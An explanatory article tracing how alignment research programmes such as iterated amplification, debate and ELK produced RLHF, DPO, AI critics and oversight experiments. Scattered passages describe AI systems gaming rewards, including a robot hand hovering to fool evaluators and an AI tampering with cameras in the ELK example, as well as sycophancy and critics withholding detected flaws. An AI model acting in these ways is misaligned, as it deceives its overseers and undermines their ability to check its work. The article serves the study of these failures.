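# Techniques from ambitious AI alignment programmes that entered ordinary use

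## What the ambitious programmes were trying to do

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers and users intend, rather than other goals that its training happened to favour. Much alignment research has modest aims, such as making a chatbot less prone to flattery. An ambitious programme is a research effort that tries to solve alignment, or a central part of it, despite a high chance of failure. Five such programmes have shaped the field since about 2016, and none has succeeded. Several have produced useful techniques as by-products, and AI companies now use some of these to train and monitor commercial models.

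### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, which is a very long calculation that turns numbers into other numbers. The fixed quantities in the calculation are called weights, and large models have many billions of them. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run the network on an enormous body of text and compare its predictions with the tokens that came next. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any text plausibly.

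Plausible text need not be true or helpful. The research group EleutherAI explains in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that the most likely continuation of a text is not always the most truthful one, because people often say false things. Developers therefore train the model further. They can give it good answers to imitate, or they can use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, each answer gets a numerical score called the reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

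Training then depends on where the reward comes from. A program can compute it for a game of Go, because the rules determine who won. Most useful tasks have no such check, so developers use human judgement, often through a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two outputs a person would prefer. In some tasks, though, a single person cannot take in enough of the situation to say whether the AI did well. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) call such tasks "beyond human scale" in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, and give the examples of setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network.

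When developers can't measure what they want to reward, they tend to substitute something measurable that usually correlates with it. This makes reward hacking possible, where the model raises the measured reward by exploiting errors in it, without doing the intended task better. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user satisfaction. Satisfaction ratings are easy to collect and provide some evidence of whether a service benefits people, but an agent strongly optimised for high ratings may manipulate users into giving them.

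Scalable oversight methods let a weaker supervisor judge the work of a more capable AI system. Three of the five programmes attempt this in some form. It remains hard to study, because a researcher who cannot judge the AI's work also has trouble judging whether an oversight method has helped. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures such as deception and sycophancy, and the best of these methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers. They chose failures that public benchmarks can measure and left aside harder problems, naming scalable oversight as an example.

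### Activations and linear probes

The methods above examine only a model's outputs, while another family of techniques examines the computation between input and output. A network works in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations, as the network processes an input. The activations differ for every input, but the weights stay fixed after training. If a layer produces *d* numbers, they form a vector *x*, or a point in *d*-dimensional space.

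In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that directions in a neural network's activation space correspond to meaningful properties of the input, which they called features. In an image network, one direction might correspond to curved edges and another to the heads of dogs. They called the claim speculative, but had come to believe it after thousands of hours of looking at individual neurons.

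A linear probe is the simplest tool for reading such a direction. It consists of a weight vector *w*, of the same length as *x*, and a threshold *t*. The probe multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results:

*w·x* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*_d *x*_d

If the score is above *t*, the probe outputs yes; otherwise it outputs no. For example, if a layer has three activations, *x* = (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe has *w* = (1, 0.5, 2) and *t* = 1, the score is 2 − 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, so the probe outputs yes. Real layers have thousands of activations, but the arithmetic is the same and takes almost no compute compared with running the model.

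To find *w* and *t*, researchers collect labelled inputs, such as statements marked true or false. They record the model's activations for each input, then fit *w* and *t* so that the scores separate the two groups as well as possible. The model's own weights do not change. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that probes are "a really simple, really boring technique" that works.

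A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) describes an image network that has a dog-head detector in one layer and detectors for snouts, fur and eyes in the layer just before it. A weighted sum of those earlier detectors predicts a dog's head very accurately, so a linear probe on the earlier layer will find a "dog detector" before the network has built one. The same limitation applies to any probe that is supposed to detect lying or harmful intent.

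### The five aims

The failure of all five programmes is compatible with present models behaving well most of the time, because the programmes were mostly aimed at future systems, whose work people will no longer be able to check unaided. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rated most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones.

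**Amplifying human judgement.** Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to the start of 2021, wanted a way to align powerful AI even if it came from scaling up existing methods, with no new theory of intelligence. He thought the simplest plausible strategy was to have people evaluate a model's actions and train it towards the ones they rate highly, but he expected simple versions to run into trouble because consequences are hard to evaluate. To address this, he proposed iterated amplification. A person splits a difficult question into easier subquestions, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer in one step, which makes its copies more useful in the next round. Success would have meant a training signal for tasks that no human can judge alone, with the person's values built in at every step.

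Christiano and colleagues tested the procedure on five small algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. A model trained this way learned them almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. The result is limited evidence about the aim itself, because a hand-written program took the human's place. The researchers acknowledged that the experiments did not show whether people can break interesting real-world tasks into pieces.

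**Debate between AI systems.** Irving, Christiano and Amodei suggested in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that two AI systems argue for their answers in front of a human judge, each rewarded only for winning. A judge who could never have found a flaw in an answer may still recognise it once an opponent points it out. The programme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters, and a person could get trustworthy answers from systems far more capable than any human. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical claim that could be true in some settings and false in others, and no one has yet shown that it holds in general for human judges and highly capable models.

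**Eliciting latent knowledge.** Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report what it knows, including facts that its trainers cannot observe and so cannot check. The programme came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. People choose among its plans by looking at what the cameras are predicted to show, so a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera looks as good as one that protects the diamond. But to predict the picture correctly, the AI must have represented the tampering somewhere. A solution to ELK would let people ask whether the diamond is really there and rely on the answer. ARC thought the core difficulty was learning to translate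 between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear account of why the problem is hard. Progress so far has been more of the second kind. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy relying only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. A model that reports its own best estimate can earn the same rewards as one that says whatever a human evaluator would judge to be true. The two differ only on questions the evaluator would get wrong, which are the questions ELK was meant to address. A given training run might still yield an honest model, and the theorem does not apply to methods that inspect the network's internals, which is one reason for the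 interest in probes.

**Reverse engineering neural networks completely.** Mechanistic interpretability studies the inner workings of neural networks. Its ambitious goal, as described in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024), is to specify a network's whole computation, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode, an informal notation for sketching algorithms. Olah explained that ordinary testing measures average behaviour on the cases one has tried, while a complete list of a model's features might support a claim such as "a model will never lie" about cases nobody has tried. He called this a "north star" and thought there was a significant chance it would not work.

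Two of the leading teams have since turned to nearer-term goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported that Google DeepMind's team had moved over the previous year from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could attack directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that Anthropic's team had also shifted its priorities substantially, towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Neither decision shows that the original goal is unreachable, and Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, has become more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks tangle unrelated concepts together, and that most neurons are understandable even in very large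 models. If he is right, the work is easier than the field had supposed, but understanding most neurons is still well short of knowing what a model will never do.

**AI with mathematical safety guarantees.** Engineers can already prove that some small, well-defined pieces of software meet their specifications. Supporters of this programme want similar proofs for powerful AI. They would write a mathematical model of the part of the world that the AI can affect, state formally which outcomes are unacceptable, and require a computer-checkable proof that the AI's actions avoid those outcomes or keep their probability below a stated limit. Developers could then rely on a guarantee covering every situation in the model instead of on testing. No general-purpose AI system has such a guarantee today. Even a flawless proof would only be as good as the model it relies on, and nobody knows how to write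 an adequate model of, say, a city or a financial market.

### Measuring what the programmes left behind

To credit a programme with a useful by-product, one needs to know how widely the technique is used and whether it came from the programme.

The adoption level shows how far a technique has spread into ordinary use. A technique is at the *research only* level if it appears in published experiments but no developer uses it regularly. At the *routine laboratory testing* level, developers repeatedly apply it to their own models, for example in safety checks before a release, but the product would run without it. At the highest level, *training and running of released products*, the technique helps shape the model that customers use or operates while they use it. The levels don't measure quality, since a company can adopt a method because it is cheap or leave a good one unused.

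The degree of descent is how directly a technique came from a programme. Descent is strongest where the same people worked on both and said that the programme motivated the technique. It is weaker where the only link is a citation, since researchers cite earlier work for many reasons, including courtesy. Where a technique only resembles what a programme proposed, with no shared people, stated motive or citation, there is little reason to credit the programme with it.

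Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model trains against a reward model built from human judgements, ranks at the top on both counts. OpenAI used it in ChatGPT, a released product. It also descends from an ambitious programme, as Christiano explained in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He already expected RLHF to have fundamental difficulties and was interested in amplification as a way past them. But every such scheme involved learning from expensive human evaluations, which most researchers he talked to before 2017 thought impractical, so he worked on RLHF to make the later steps possible. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017 with a similar plan, to start from RLHF and go beyond it using debate. Members of the same team later began applying the results in production.

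This is a participant's recollection, written after the method had become famous, and such accounts can make the past look neater than it was. But an older document, the 2018 debate proposal by Irving and colleagues, supports it. They already planned to train models to predict the human judge's decisions, because people would not have time to judge every debate, and they took the technique from Christiano's 2017 work on human preferences. EleutherAI's project on extracting knowledge from language models is more loosely tied to its programme. It takes its problem from ARC's report and builds on a method by Collin Burns and colleagues, so it counts as descent by citation, at the research-only level.

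## Learning a reward from human comparisons

Christiano saw RLHF as a first step towards amplification. He had been writing about training on human evaluations since 2015. He worried that consequences were difficult to judge, and also that a model that behaved well throughout training might later cause harm too quickly for anyone to correct it. He therefore also planned to use adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it on them.

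Some researchers thought training on human judgements was impractical because a reinforcement learning agent may need thousands of hours of experience to master a task, and nobody can pay people to score all of it. When Christiano joined OpenAI full time in 2017, he considered avoiding the expense by using a program in place of the human, according to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more compelling.

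### Earlier work on human feedback

Researchers had already been training agents on human feedback for years. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) presented TAMER, a framework in which a person watches an agent and sends it positive or negative signals. The system learns a model of those signals, and the agent uses the model to choose its actions. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) noted that this kind of teaching can greatly reduce the experience an agent needs. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes COACH, an algorithm that uses similar signals to adjust the agent's estimate of how much better an action is than its usual behaviour.

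Christiano, Leike and colleagues acknowledged in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as work that Riad Akrour and colleagues published in 2012 and 2014. Akrour's group learned a reward from people's preferences between whole runs of an agent. Their continuous tasks had only four degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), and the reward was a weighted sum of features chosen by hand. In a 2012 paper, Aaron Wilson and colleagues used comparisons between pairs of short clips, but they simulated the answers.

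Learning a reward from preferences is older than Christiano's programme. The 2017 project made it work with deep neural networks, on robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and on video games with no hand-chosen features. Using short clips helped to limit the human time needed. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's experiments did, in less than ten times as much human time.

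### The 2017 algorithm

The system contains two neural networks: an agent, which chooses actions, and a reward model, which scores them. Training repeats four steps.

1. The agent acts in its environment, at first at random, and the software cuts pairs of clips from the recording, each one to two seconds long.
2. A person watches both clips and picks the one that comes closer to the goal. The person can also call a tie or decline to compare them.
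3. The software adjusts the reward model so that its scores fit all the answers so far.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to earn high scores from the reward model. The agent's new behaviour supplies the next clips.

In practice these steps run side by side, so the agent keeps practising while the person is still answering.

The third step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. If *r*_a and *r*_b are the total scores of clips a and b, the reward model predicts

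P(a preferred to b) = exp(*r*_a) / (exp(*r*_a) + exp(*r*_b))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea. The gap between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

Suppose clip a scores 2 and clip b scores 1. The predicted probability that a person chooses a is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), or about 0.73. The person chooses b, which the model gave a probability of 0.27. The training error is the negative logarithm of that probability, −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31; it would have been 0.31 if the person had chosen a. Because the person chose b, gradient descent raises *r*_b and lowers *r*_a, each in proportion to 0.73, the probability the model gave to a. If the scores could be adjusted directly, a step of size 1 would raise b to 1.73 and lower a to 1.27, and the predicted probability of choosing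 b would become 0.61. In practice, gradient descent changes the network's weights, so a single answer also shifts the scores of similar clips that nobody has watched. A few hundred answers can therefore guide an agent through a very large amount of experience.

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two clips' scores. Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change it, so the software rescales the scores before the agent trains on them. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because human raters make some mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. They chose comparisons over numerical ratings because people compared clips more consistently than they rated them.

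### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

The first experiments used tasks with a known reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to measure its progress. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. In one task, with a four-legged robot, human feedback worked clearly better than simulated feedback that followed the true reward exactly. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips where the robot was standing upright, which turned out to be a useful hint.

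Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons each. In the driving game Enduro, human raters rewarded any progress towards passing another car, and the agent did better than an agent trained with the same algorithm on the game's own score. In Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

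The researchers then turned to behaviour for which no reward existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright after about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) contrasts this with a reward function that its researchers spent two hours writing by hand. That function also produced a backflip, but a much less elegant one. Members of the team gave the feedback for these new behaviours, so the backflip is weaker evidence about untrained raters than the earlier tasks, where contractors made most of the comparisons.

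These results showed that human feedback need not be too expensive, at least for games and simulated robots. People judged less than 1% of the agent's behaviour. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in human labour, based on 5,000 comparisons at the US minimum wage. Reducing human time further would have made little difference.

The experiments also showed why the fourth step has to feed back into the first. When people's answers came only from the start of training, the reward model had to score situations unlike any it had learned from. In Pong, some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) called this reward hacking in *Learning through human feedback*.

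### From games to language

Christiano wanted to move on to language models straight away. He built a prototype with Alec Radford in mid-2017, but the language models of the time did not look promising enough to scale up. Irving started a larger team in 2018. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reported the team's first results, which came from applying the method to GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 774 million weights.

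Later work applied the method to text instead of clips. Labellers saw four continuations of a passage and picked the best, for example the happiest or the most vividly descriptive. When the model was tuned with 5,000 such choices, labellers preferred its text to the original model's at least 86% of the time on both tasks.

Language models needed a further safeguard. A model trained only to sound happy could drift into incoherent text that the reward model happened to score highly. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

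*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log( π(*y*|*x*) / ρ(*y*|*x*) )

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer and *r* the reward model's score. The model in training gives the answer probability π(*y*|*x*), the starting model gives it ρ(*y*|*x*), and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. If *β* is 0.1 and training has made an answer 20 times as likely, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.30. The answer's reward score must be at least that much higher to offset the penalty. The average of ln(π/ρ) over the model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty keeps the model's answers close to the kind of text for which the reward model's scores are meaningful, and it also preserves variety.

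The method worked less well for summarisation. After training on 60,000 human judgements, the models were what Ziegler and colleagues called "smart copiers". They copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers nonetheless preferred the results to summaries written by people, by 96% to 4% on Reddit posts. Copying keeps a summary accurate, and the instructions had not told labellers to penalise it. But the researchers suspected that some labellers were just checking for copied sentences, because that is a quick way to confirm accuracy. The training worked as designed, but the labellers' judgements did not capture what the researchers meant by a good summary.

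Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, dealt with this mainly by managing the labelling better. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and collected comparisons in large batches, which made quality easier to check. Labellers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. People preferred the summaries of a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to the Reddit posters' own 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries. The tuned models wrote longer summaries, which explained some of their advantage, but most of it remained when the researchers controlled for length.

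### InstructGPT

By then Irving had left for DeepMind and Christiano was leading the team. Christiano considered the summarisation method nearly ready for production, and some of his colleagues began applying it to OpenAI's commercial models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the result, a family of models called InstructGPT. The researchers started from GPT-3, which could continue text fluently but often failed to do what a user had asked.

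About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. They then ranked four to nine model answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. A reward model with 6 billion weights learned from these comparisons. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly, with the same kind of drift penalty as before.

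Labellers preferred the answers of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion weights, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good behaviour. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

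The comparison across sizes measures how well the answers suited the people asking, and is only weak evidence of how much each model knew. On a benchmark of truthfulness, the 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. Human comparisons were also only part of the training. Models that had only imitated the contractors' example answers already beat GPT-3, and reinforcement learning added a further gain. Christiano wrote in 2023 that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF, and that people overestimate how much RLHF changes a model's behaviour compared with the alternatives.

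The method spread partly because it needed little computing. Tuning the largest model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. The first tuned models lost some ability on standard language tests, but the researchers recovered most of it by mixing pretraining text into the final stage. Critics and defenders of the research still dispute whether its later use in ChatGPT sped up AI progress dangerously.

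### Removing the separate reward model

RLHF in this form is awkward to run, because developers have to train several networks and generate fresh text throughout. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to learn from the same comparisons without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. They began with a known result. If training could perfectly balance the reward against the drift penalty, the final model would be

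π(*y*|*x*) = ρ(*y*|*x*) exp( *r*(*x*, *y*) / *β* ) / *Z*(*x*)

The best model, in other words, takes the starting model's probabilities and boosts each answer according to its reward. *Z*(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it sums over every possible answer. But the equation also works in reverse and gives the reward in terms of the model:

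*r*(*x*, *y*) = *β* log( π(*y*|*x*) / ρ(*y*|*x*) ) + *β* log *Z*(*x*)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so their *Z* terms are equal and cancel. The prediction of the person's choice then depends only on the language model and its starting point, and ordinary gradient descent can improve it directly.

For example, if *β* is 1 and training has doubled the probability of answer a and halved that of answer b, the exponentials of their implied rewards are 2 and 0.5. The predicted probability that a person prefers a is then 2 / 2.5, or 0.8. Training pushes the two probabilities a little further apart if the person did prefer a, and pushes them back much harder if the person preferred b.

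Rafailov and colleagues tested the method on models with up to 6 billion weights, where it matched or beat RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering in dialogue. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert (2026) estimates that it achieves roughly 80% or more of the final performance for far less money and effort. Lambert has used it to build several open models and describes it as the dominant method among such models in 2024. One drawback is that the standard version learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so people cannot correct new behaviour as it emerges during training. Such corrections had been very important in Pong.

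### Human comparisons in 2026

Two newer sources of reward have partly replaced human comparisons. In RLAIF, another AI model makes the comparisons. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, for instance by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or by running tests on code. RLVR needs no reward model whose flaws training could exploit, although a test suite can still miss errors. The Tülu 3 project named the method in 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 made it popular in 2025.

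Lambert reports that developers now use far more computing at every stage after pretraining, with a growing share going to RLVR. He says RLVR is typically used for mathematical reasoning and RLHF for the style of a chatbot's answers. This division makes sense because no program can check whether an explanation suits a six-year-old. He adds that human preferences "haven't gone away" but are changing more slowly and attracting less attention, and that much of what people call RLHF now runs on AI feedback.

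*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined the public documentation of six model families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini. It found that developers rely increasingly on model-generated data, and that recent documents do not disclose how companies collect human feedback. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what share of the comparisons behind a current commercial model comes from people. Learning from comparisons clearly belongs at the highest adoption level, the training of released products, but the evidence that people still make most of those comparisons is much weaker.

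### Where the method fails

A reward model only approximates human judgement, and heavy training against it exploits its errors. Stiennon and colleagues measured this by training a series of summarisers against one reward model, with weaker and weaker drift penalties. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, the reward model predicted further gains while human ratings fell, and eventually its scores were inversely related to people's preferences. A larger reward model or more comparisons would make such errors rarer, but the gains were modest. Doubling the amount of data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points.

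A reward model that copied the raters' judgement perfectly would also copy their mistakes. In one of the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to hover in the camera's line of sight, where it looked as if it had hold of the object, and the human evaluators approved. OpenAI fixed this case by adding thick lines to the image to help people judge depth. That worked because the researchers knew what a real grasp looked like. When the AI's work is too complicated for its supervisors to understand, they don't know how to make the mistakes easier to see.

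Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, can arise without any such deception. Comparisons record what raters approve of, so if raters tend to favour answers that agree with them, the reward model will learn to score agreement highly. Ouyang and colleagues suspected a similar cause for a milder fault, InstructGPT's tendency to hedge, because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there were too many factors to predict the outcome.

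The reward model also depends on who the raters are. InstructGPT's labellers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They followed OpenAI's written instructions and agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Most comparisons had only one labeller, to limit costs. Where people disagree about what makes a good answer, the reward model learns a mixture of their views, weighted by who did the labelling.

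### The unfinished part of the plan

Christiano had hoped to have RLHF working on language models in the first half of 2018 and a prototype of amplification by the end of that year. He later judged both estimates too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. RLHF did eventually work on language models. For amplification, his team began work on simple settings in which people needed AI help with subtasks, and Ouyang and colleagues mention a related project on summarising whole books, where raters cannot easily check the summaries themselves.

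In 2023, Christiano's list of the research he most wanted to see still included the problems that amplification and adversarial training were meant to solve. He wanted ways to train AI systems to answer correctly when human overseers cannot easily judge the answers, and ways to prevent failures too rare to show up in the training data. InstructGPT's developers had not tried to solve the second problem. They suggested that labellers could deliberately search for the model's worst behaviour and add it to the training data, but left this for future work.

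## AI critics and AI feedback

Human comparisons help only if people can tell which answer is better. Two proposals from 2018 aimed to help people supervise harder tasks by giving them AI helpers. Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification, in which the helpers answer parts of a hard question and a new model learns to imitate the combined answer. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed recursive reward modelling, in which the helpers assist the person who gives the reward. In both, each trained model then helps supervise a more capable one.

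### Splitting up a hard question

Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a city's public transit system. A model could learn to imitate people's judgements of such designs, but those judgements may be poor. It could also learn from how real systems turn out, but each result takes about ten years.

With amplification, the person asks copies of the model which design is more useful, which costs less and what might go wrong with each. Early in training the copies can't answer these questions, so training starts with smaller ones, such as what a similar project cost to build. A person can answer that unaided, and the model learns to copy the answer. The person can then estimate this design's construction cost by asking the model what similar projects cost and how this one differs. Once the model can estimate construction costs in one step, the person can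 add the costs of maintenance and disruption to compare the designs' total costs. While combining the answers, the person also makes value judgements, such as how much costs now matter compared with costs in thirty years, and the model is supposed to learn these along with the facts.

If the model imitated perfectly, its ability would grow very quickly. Suppose every question splits into three. After one round, the model would match one person working alone. After two rounds, it would match a team of four, made up of one person and three such helpers. It would match a team of 13 after three rounds and 29,524 after ten. Each split needs to improve the combined answer only slightly for the model to have something to learn.

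To save human time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers. In the puzzle experiments, this took between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations per task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Real questions would probably need far more demonstrations.

### Helping the person who gives the reward

Recursive reward modelling starts with ordinary reward modelling on a task where people can judge the results. The resulting model helps people judge work on a harder task, and the model trained on that task helps with the next. Leike and colleagues imagine training an AI to write a fantasy novel. Reading a whole novel for every comparison would be too slow, so helper models summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing the novel, and people can train the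 helpers by judging their work directly.

The proposal assumes that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues acknowledged that this assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, although asking for an explanation gives the evaluator something to check. They left open whether a helper's small mistakes would cause larger mistakes in the next model.

Jan Leike, the proposal's lead author, took over Christiano's old team at OpenAI in 2021. He also co-authored the company's later papers on book summaries, critics and step-by-step rewards, so the link between the programme and its by-products is unusually direct.

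### Summarising books by parts

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried the idea on whole novels. GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at once, while the training books averaged more than 100,000 words. A simple program cut each book into sections, and the model summarised each one. The model then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. At each level, human labellers wrote example summaries or compared two of the model's summaries, looking only at the text the model had been given. Collecting the same feedback from people who had read the entire book would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgement.

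For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. They gave over 5% of the best model's summaries 6 out of 7, a score some human-written summaries also received. But on average the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and many read like lists of events.

Some of the errors came from splitting books into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model was given only that passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single level, because mistakes from every level added up. This is some evidence that the worry about accumulating errors was justified, at least for a method that never goes back to the original text.

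The project used only part of amplification. A fixed program split up the book, and Wu and colleagues did not train a model to produce the final summary directly from the full text.

### Ought and Elicit

Ought, a non-profit research lab, studied whether people can split up real tasks in experiments where participants each spent a few minutes on a small piece of a problem without seeing the rest. The experiments did not settle the question, and Wu and colleagues cite Ought's 2020 work when they call it open.

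Ought went on to build Elicit, a research assistant that breaks a literature review into steps, such as finding relevant papers and extracting the same details from each. Language models carry out the steps, and the user can check the results against the papers. Elicit became a separate company in 2023. It ranks highly for both adoption and descent because it is a released product from people who had worked on the programme. It took the splitting of tasks from amplification, but not the repeated training that was supposed to produce ever more capable helpers.

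### Critics that find flaws

A critic is a model that reads an answer and describes what is wrong with it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models on criticisms written by people. The models then criticised summaries of particular aspects of a text, such as a story's setting. Labellers who saw eight of the models' criticisms found about 50% more flaws than labellers who saw none.

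The researchers also asked people to write summaries with a well-hidden flaw, because labellers might have been accepting bad suggestions from the critic. Other labellers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the critic's help, compared with 27% without it. The share of valid criticisms barely changed, at 71% with help and 73% without. Most of the additional flaws found with help were minor.

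Larger models were better at criticising their own summaries, even though those summaries had fewer obvious flaws. But models could often tell that an answer was bad without being able to explain why, and Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that this gap shrank as models grew. Such a critic may therefore leave out flaws it can detect.

### Testing oversight with non-experts

Researchers testing whether a helper improves oversight need tasks where they know the right answer but the supervisor does not. Ajeya Cotra proposed such a test in 2021, called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between the supervisors' and the experts'. The supervisors try to get good work out of the model without expert help, and the experts then check the result.

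In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version at Anthropic, with answer keys in place of experts. People answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a model that often made mistakes. One set of questions came from specialist exams. The other was about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and people had only five minutes for each question.

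| Average accuracy | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either did alone, which is the least any such scheme must achieve. Participants learned to ask about each possible answer separately and to restart the conversation when they suspected an error.

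The experiment included results from only eight people, after the researchers excluded two others who scored too well unaided to stand in for non-experts. The researchers also showed participants the correct answer after each question, which nobody could do when supervising a model that knows more than any expert. The participants could also be badly overconfident. On the exam questions where their combined vote gave 99% confidence, they were right only 81% of the time.

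### CriticGPT

OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to find bugs in ChatGPT's code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into working answers and describe them. The contractors then ranked several criticisms of the altered code, and could easily see which critics had missed the bug because they knew where it was. OpenAI trained the critic on these rankings with RLHF.

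Reviewers preferred CriticGPT's criticisms of ChatGPT's own mistakes to those of experienced contractors 63% of the time. The contractors had spent a median of about 50 minutes on each answer. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, but it was more likely to report trivial or imaginary problems. Contractors who used CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and they reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did by itself.

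The critic was also useful outside programming. OpenAI ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which contained no code. In 24% of the cases where it reported a problem, a second reviewer agreed that the problem was serious and gave the answer a low rating. Second reviewers who saw no criticism gave ratings that low only 6% of the time.

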